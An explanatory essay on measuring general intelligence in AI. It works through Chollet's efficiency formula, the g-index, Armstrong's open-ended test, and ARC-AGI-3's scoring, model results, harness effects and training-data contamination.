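A system can score high on any of these tests by learning quickly or by preparing for a long time, so *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, two systems with the same score can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed far more preparation.

### The formula, term by term

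Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. For example, a method for training neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program. The system trains on some situations from a task, and the program it produces is then tested on new ones. The program's average result on the new situations is its skill.

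The intelligence of a system is the average, over a set of tasks, of

ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*),

summing over every course of training *C* that brings the system up to the required skill.

Chollet calls the set of tasks the scope. To measure human-like intelligence, he would choose tasks that people can learn. He rejects a single scale for all possible minds, such as universal intelligence, because he thinks we can only assess tasks relevant to us. Two systems must share a scope for a fair comparison. Otherwise, a system that could learn only chess might be scored on chess alone, with no failures to lower its average.

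θ is the required skill, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it, so the tester has to choose weights for this measure too. *p*(*C*) is the probability of each course of training. A system that would reach the required skill in only half of its possible courses loses half its credit for the task.

The last three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let *S* be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and let *K*(*S* | *x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it has *x* to work with. Prior knowledge is the share of *S* that the system has before training:

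*P* = [*K*(*S*) − *K*(*S* | system)] / *K*(*S*).

Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing a lot of geography adds almost nothing to a system's prior knowledge of chess.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of *S* that is still missing when we combine the untrained system with *R*, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples:

*GD* = *K*(*S* | system, *R*) / *K*(*S*).

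Chollet's wording describes this as the share that *R* explains, but the formula gives the share it leaves unexplained.

In one of his examples, a program has to label points on a line as true or false. It trains on two points, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A short program, "true if the number is above 0", labels both correctly but fails on a new point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the new point right. Handling new situations can therefore require more information than fitting the training examples does.

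If the shortest program for the training examples also works on the new situations, *GD* is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence. The same is true if the developer has built in the solution. The system described earlier, with a separate program for each of the twenty tests in a battery, would get zero on all of them.

Experience, *E*, is the amount of relevant information in the training data that is new to the system. Chollet measures this at every step, adds up the results and divides the total by *K*(*S*).

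### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners both start with 200 of those bits. Ten lessons contain the other 800, at 80 bits each. The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time. The slow learner absorbs only 8 new bits at a time, so it has to go through each lesson ten times. On the first pass, the lesson contains 80 bits that it lacks, then 72, and so on down to 8. These add up to 440 bits per lesson and 4,400 across all ten lessons.

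| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons, including repeats | 10 | 100 |
| Prior knowledge, *P* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty, *GD* | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Both learners reach the same skill level, so an ordinary test would score them equally. By Chollet's formula, the faster learner is 4.6 times as intelligent on this task. Giving it the other 90 lessons wouldn't change its result, because they contain nothing new to it.

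Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and test design, and doesn't claim it is the only correct definition. He calls it "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge," so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He says a test for both people and machines should assume only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of basic, probably innate ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry.

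### An attempt to compute it

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) replaced Chollet's uncomputable terms with computable ones. The resulting generalisation index, or g-index, is named after the g factor but measures something different.

A system receives a task in English, such as searching Google and saving the results to a file, and writes a program by connecting ready-made blocks. Its performance θ depends on how closely this program matches a reference program. If both programs have four blocks, and three of them match perfectly and have the same connections, θ is (3 × 3)/(4 × 4), or 0.56. A program that does the task differently can score lower.

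The distance Ω runs from 0, if the reference program is identical to one in the training data, to 1, if it has nothing in common with any of them. Each task contributes

√(e^(12θ) × Σ *W* e^(10Ω) / (ρ + *E*)),

summing over the domains in the training data. *W* falls as the number of examples from a domain rises, ρ stands for prior knowledge, and *E* is the logarithm of the computing used in training. The g-index is the average contribution.

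Venkatasubramanian and colleagues gave four language models extra training on examples from 16 kinds of task. The smallest model had the highest g-index, 7,903, with a θ of 0.697. A model more than four times its size had a slightly better θ, 0.708, but a g-index of only 6,390, because it used twice as many examples and over 40 times as much computing. A measure of efficiency should be able to rank a system higher for using fewer examples and less computing, even when its θ is slightly lower.

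All four models had already learned from large amounts of text, but the experiment gave their prior knowledge the same negligible value, so the largest input to their skill had no effect on the ranking. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how to measure prior knowledge fairly. They suggest testing a system with and without a particular piece of knowledge, and wonder whether human prior knowledge should count as infinite.

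The tasks also required little generalisation, with an average distance from the training data of 0.09. A flaw in the formula can hide this, because it sums over domains and so gives a system credit for the distance between a test and unrelated training examples. Suppose a system trains on 160 examples from a test's own domain, at a distance of 0.09. Adding one example from an unrelated domain, at a distance of 0.95, would multiply its score by more than 200, even if the system learned nothing from that example.

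The penalty for computing is also very weak. For the smallest model, raising θ by 0.1 would make up for using more than a billion times as much computing, so a developer with enough money could still get a high g-index. The paper describes the index as incomplete and its formula as likely to change, but these problems make the current numbers a poor measure of learning efficiency.

### A test that stays open until the last minute

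In *General intelligence test*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a test without a formula. No algorithm can do well in every environment, so Armstrong defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't act stupidly in a novel environment. The idea came from a debate about the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Armstrong wouldn't accept a pass as proof of general intelligence if developers had optimised the machine for the test, because internet data and some clever algorithms might be enough to handle the vast number of possible conversations.

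Armstrong's solution is to leave the test open until the tester gives it, and to let the tester change the rules or even cheat. The choice of task hardly matters, as long as it could have been anything. Repairing a bicycle would be good evidence of generality if the tester might just as easily have asked the system to run a shop, but much weaker evidence if the developers knew the task in advance.

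Commenters objected that "stupidly" is undefined, and Armstrong agreed that it wasn't yet well defined. One commenter suggested that it means failing to achieve a substantial part of one's goals. That seems too harsh, because anyone can fail at a very hard task without being stupid. It would be better to say that a system acts stupidly if it does much worse than most people who are also seeing the task for the first time, with the same information. Stupidity in this sense can be measured, at least for tasks that people can attempt.

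Another objection was that people would fail too, since they struggle even with ordinary new tasks such as finding a typo in a web page's code. One commenter imagined a world where anything that has happened before is less likely to happen again, but another replied that people would notice this and adapt. Armstrong accepts that people are stupid in many domains and concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree. Groups of people with computers and plenty of time have more of it than individuals. The tester should therefore measure how often a system acts stupidly rather than fail it after one mistake.

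Measuring how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks takes many tests. A system that acts stupidly in one novel environment out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test, but only a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row. If every system gets different tasks, it is also hard to tell whether one did better or just had easier tasks. A compromise is to give every system the same tasks and keep them private.

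### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The ARC-AGI series of benchmarks takes this approach. Chollet published the first version alongside the 2019 definition. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern. The tasks rely only on Core Knowledge, and each has its own rule.

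ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for an unusually long time. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the 2024 winner solved 53.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but uses rules that take more steps to work out. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that the average person solved 60% of these tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

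In ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, the test-taker plays games without being told the rules or the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas.

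The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The other 110 are private, like the held-out tasks in DeepMind's framework, and are harder than the public games and deliberately different from them. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

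Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

### How actions become a score

The score depends on how many actions a system takes, including those it uses to explore. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system completes the level in *a* actions, it scores (*h*/*a*)². Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. To save money, the tester stops the system once it has taken five times the median number of human actions on a level.

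The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Later levels also count for more. Here is an imaginary game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2/15 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 |
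| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5/15 |

The system completes four of the five levels but scores only 32% on the game. The total score is the average over all the games.

A system that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which can make up for a little inefficiency on other levels. The paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula squares that limit and would allow 132%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that fails the last of five levels gets at most 67%.

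Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can think for any length of time between moves, and the tools it uses while thinking do not add to its action count.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This is extremely low, because completing just the first level of every game as efficiently as the human baseline would earn nearly 7%. Progress was slow at first and then very fast:

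| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz gives Claude's score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

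The September results also went against ARC Prize's prediction that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people. On the adapted setup, with the model's reasoning effort at its maximum, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes in a compact notation that it invented for each game, recording where objects were and what each control did.

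It was much less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### What the two setups measure

The setups differ mostly in memory. In July, the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then ran the model with software that kept its reasoning between moves and summarised older material when the record got too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled. ARC Prize replied that using one setup for every company's models keeps the comparison fair.

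By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both a standard and an adapted setup. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves reasoning that outsiders can't see. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% on the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, while its scores on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. This suggests that Astra could usually work out how a game worked but often lost track of what it had worked out when only its notes were kept.

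The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses the gap to criticise OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. Readers do need to see both numbers, but the title goes too far, because the adapted harness (the software around the model) preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no strategy for the games. People remember their earlier reasoning as they play, so the adapted setup is arguably closer to the human test.

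The standard setup is better for comparing models because it gives them all the same interface. But it measures both how well they learn and how well they write notes for themselves, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead of nearly nine points over GPT-6.2 Astra could come from either ability.

Some harnesses do much more than preserve a model's reasoning. A team at Duke University developed one using a few of the public games, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports the foundation's tests of it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game.

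Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. They reached 99% on the public games. But when a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model and kept the higher score. The public games are also easier, and anyone designing a harness can see them. The result is good evidence that this method suits the games, but weak evidence of how a model would do on games nobody on the team had seen.

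Even a perfect score on private games leaves a lot untested. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that full marks would not be "proof of achieving AGI," and it repeated the warning after Astra's results. Unlike most other problems, the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A system that learns these games as quickly as people might still be slow to learn a task with no clear sign of success, such as calming an angry customer.

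### Drawing tests from games that people make

A benchmark needs replacing when models get full marks, but designing new games is slow. The foundation's designers often found it harder to think of a game than to build it. AI GameStore, a 2026 proposal, would instead draw its tests from the large and growing supply of games that people make for one another.

A supply of games would give testers a population of tasks to sample from, which most batteries lack. If a model averaged 60% on 100 games drawn at random, and its scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over the whole supply would probably be between 54% and 66%. Testers could draw new games every year without waiting for a new benchmark to be designed.

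The disadvantage is that models may already know a lot about these games. People publish reviews, guides and discussions of strategy for popular games, and these can end up in training data. Using only games that came out after a model's training would help, but many new games reuse the rules of old ones. The supply of games also reflects what people enjoy and will pay for, so a random sample would probably contain far more shooting than negotiating.

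### Prior knowledge and preparation

Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, but nobody can read a trained model's prior knowledge from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To make prior knowledge less important, ARC-AGI-3 uses games that require only Core Knowledge. People and models still don't start out equal, because a person sees shapes on the screen at a glance, while a model may receive the same picture as 4,096 numbers.

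*DiG-bench* (2026) tested the effect of the format by imitating the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official benchmark, completed every level of all five games, averaging 29 steps per level against 47 for people. The result suggests that some of the original human advantage came from better visual perception rather than faster learning, although five games are a small sample and the public games are easier than the private ones.

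A benchmark score also doesn't estimate the quantity the formula defines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but an action count measures only the experience a system gets during the test. Suppose one model starts a game with 20% of the information in the solution, and another, trained on a million similar games, starts with 90%. Generalisation difficulty can't exceed the share of information missing at the start, so it is at most 0.8 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. If neither wastes any information, *P* + *E* is 1 for both, and the formula can give the first model up to eight times as much credit. But the second has less to learn during the game, so it will probably need fewer actions and score higher on ARC-AGI-3.

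Developers can prepare a model in this way without seeing any private tasks. They can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful solutions and repeat. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this can produce millions of tasks, and that the foundation believes something like it happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying which colours they stood for or mentioning the benchmark. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

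This is strong evidence that ARC-AGI material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from it. The foundation responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. It also tries to keep systems built specifically for the benchmark off its official leaderboard. Testers can easily enforce this for a harness by leaving it out, but enforcing it for training is much harder because training happens inside the company.

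The competition, by contrast, is open to specialised systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system tests its guesses about each game with short series of moves and saves confirmed rules to files. Frieder didn't train it on the test games, and credits its performance to many separate choices about design and training. Its score therefore partly measures how well its developer understood this type of task.
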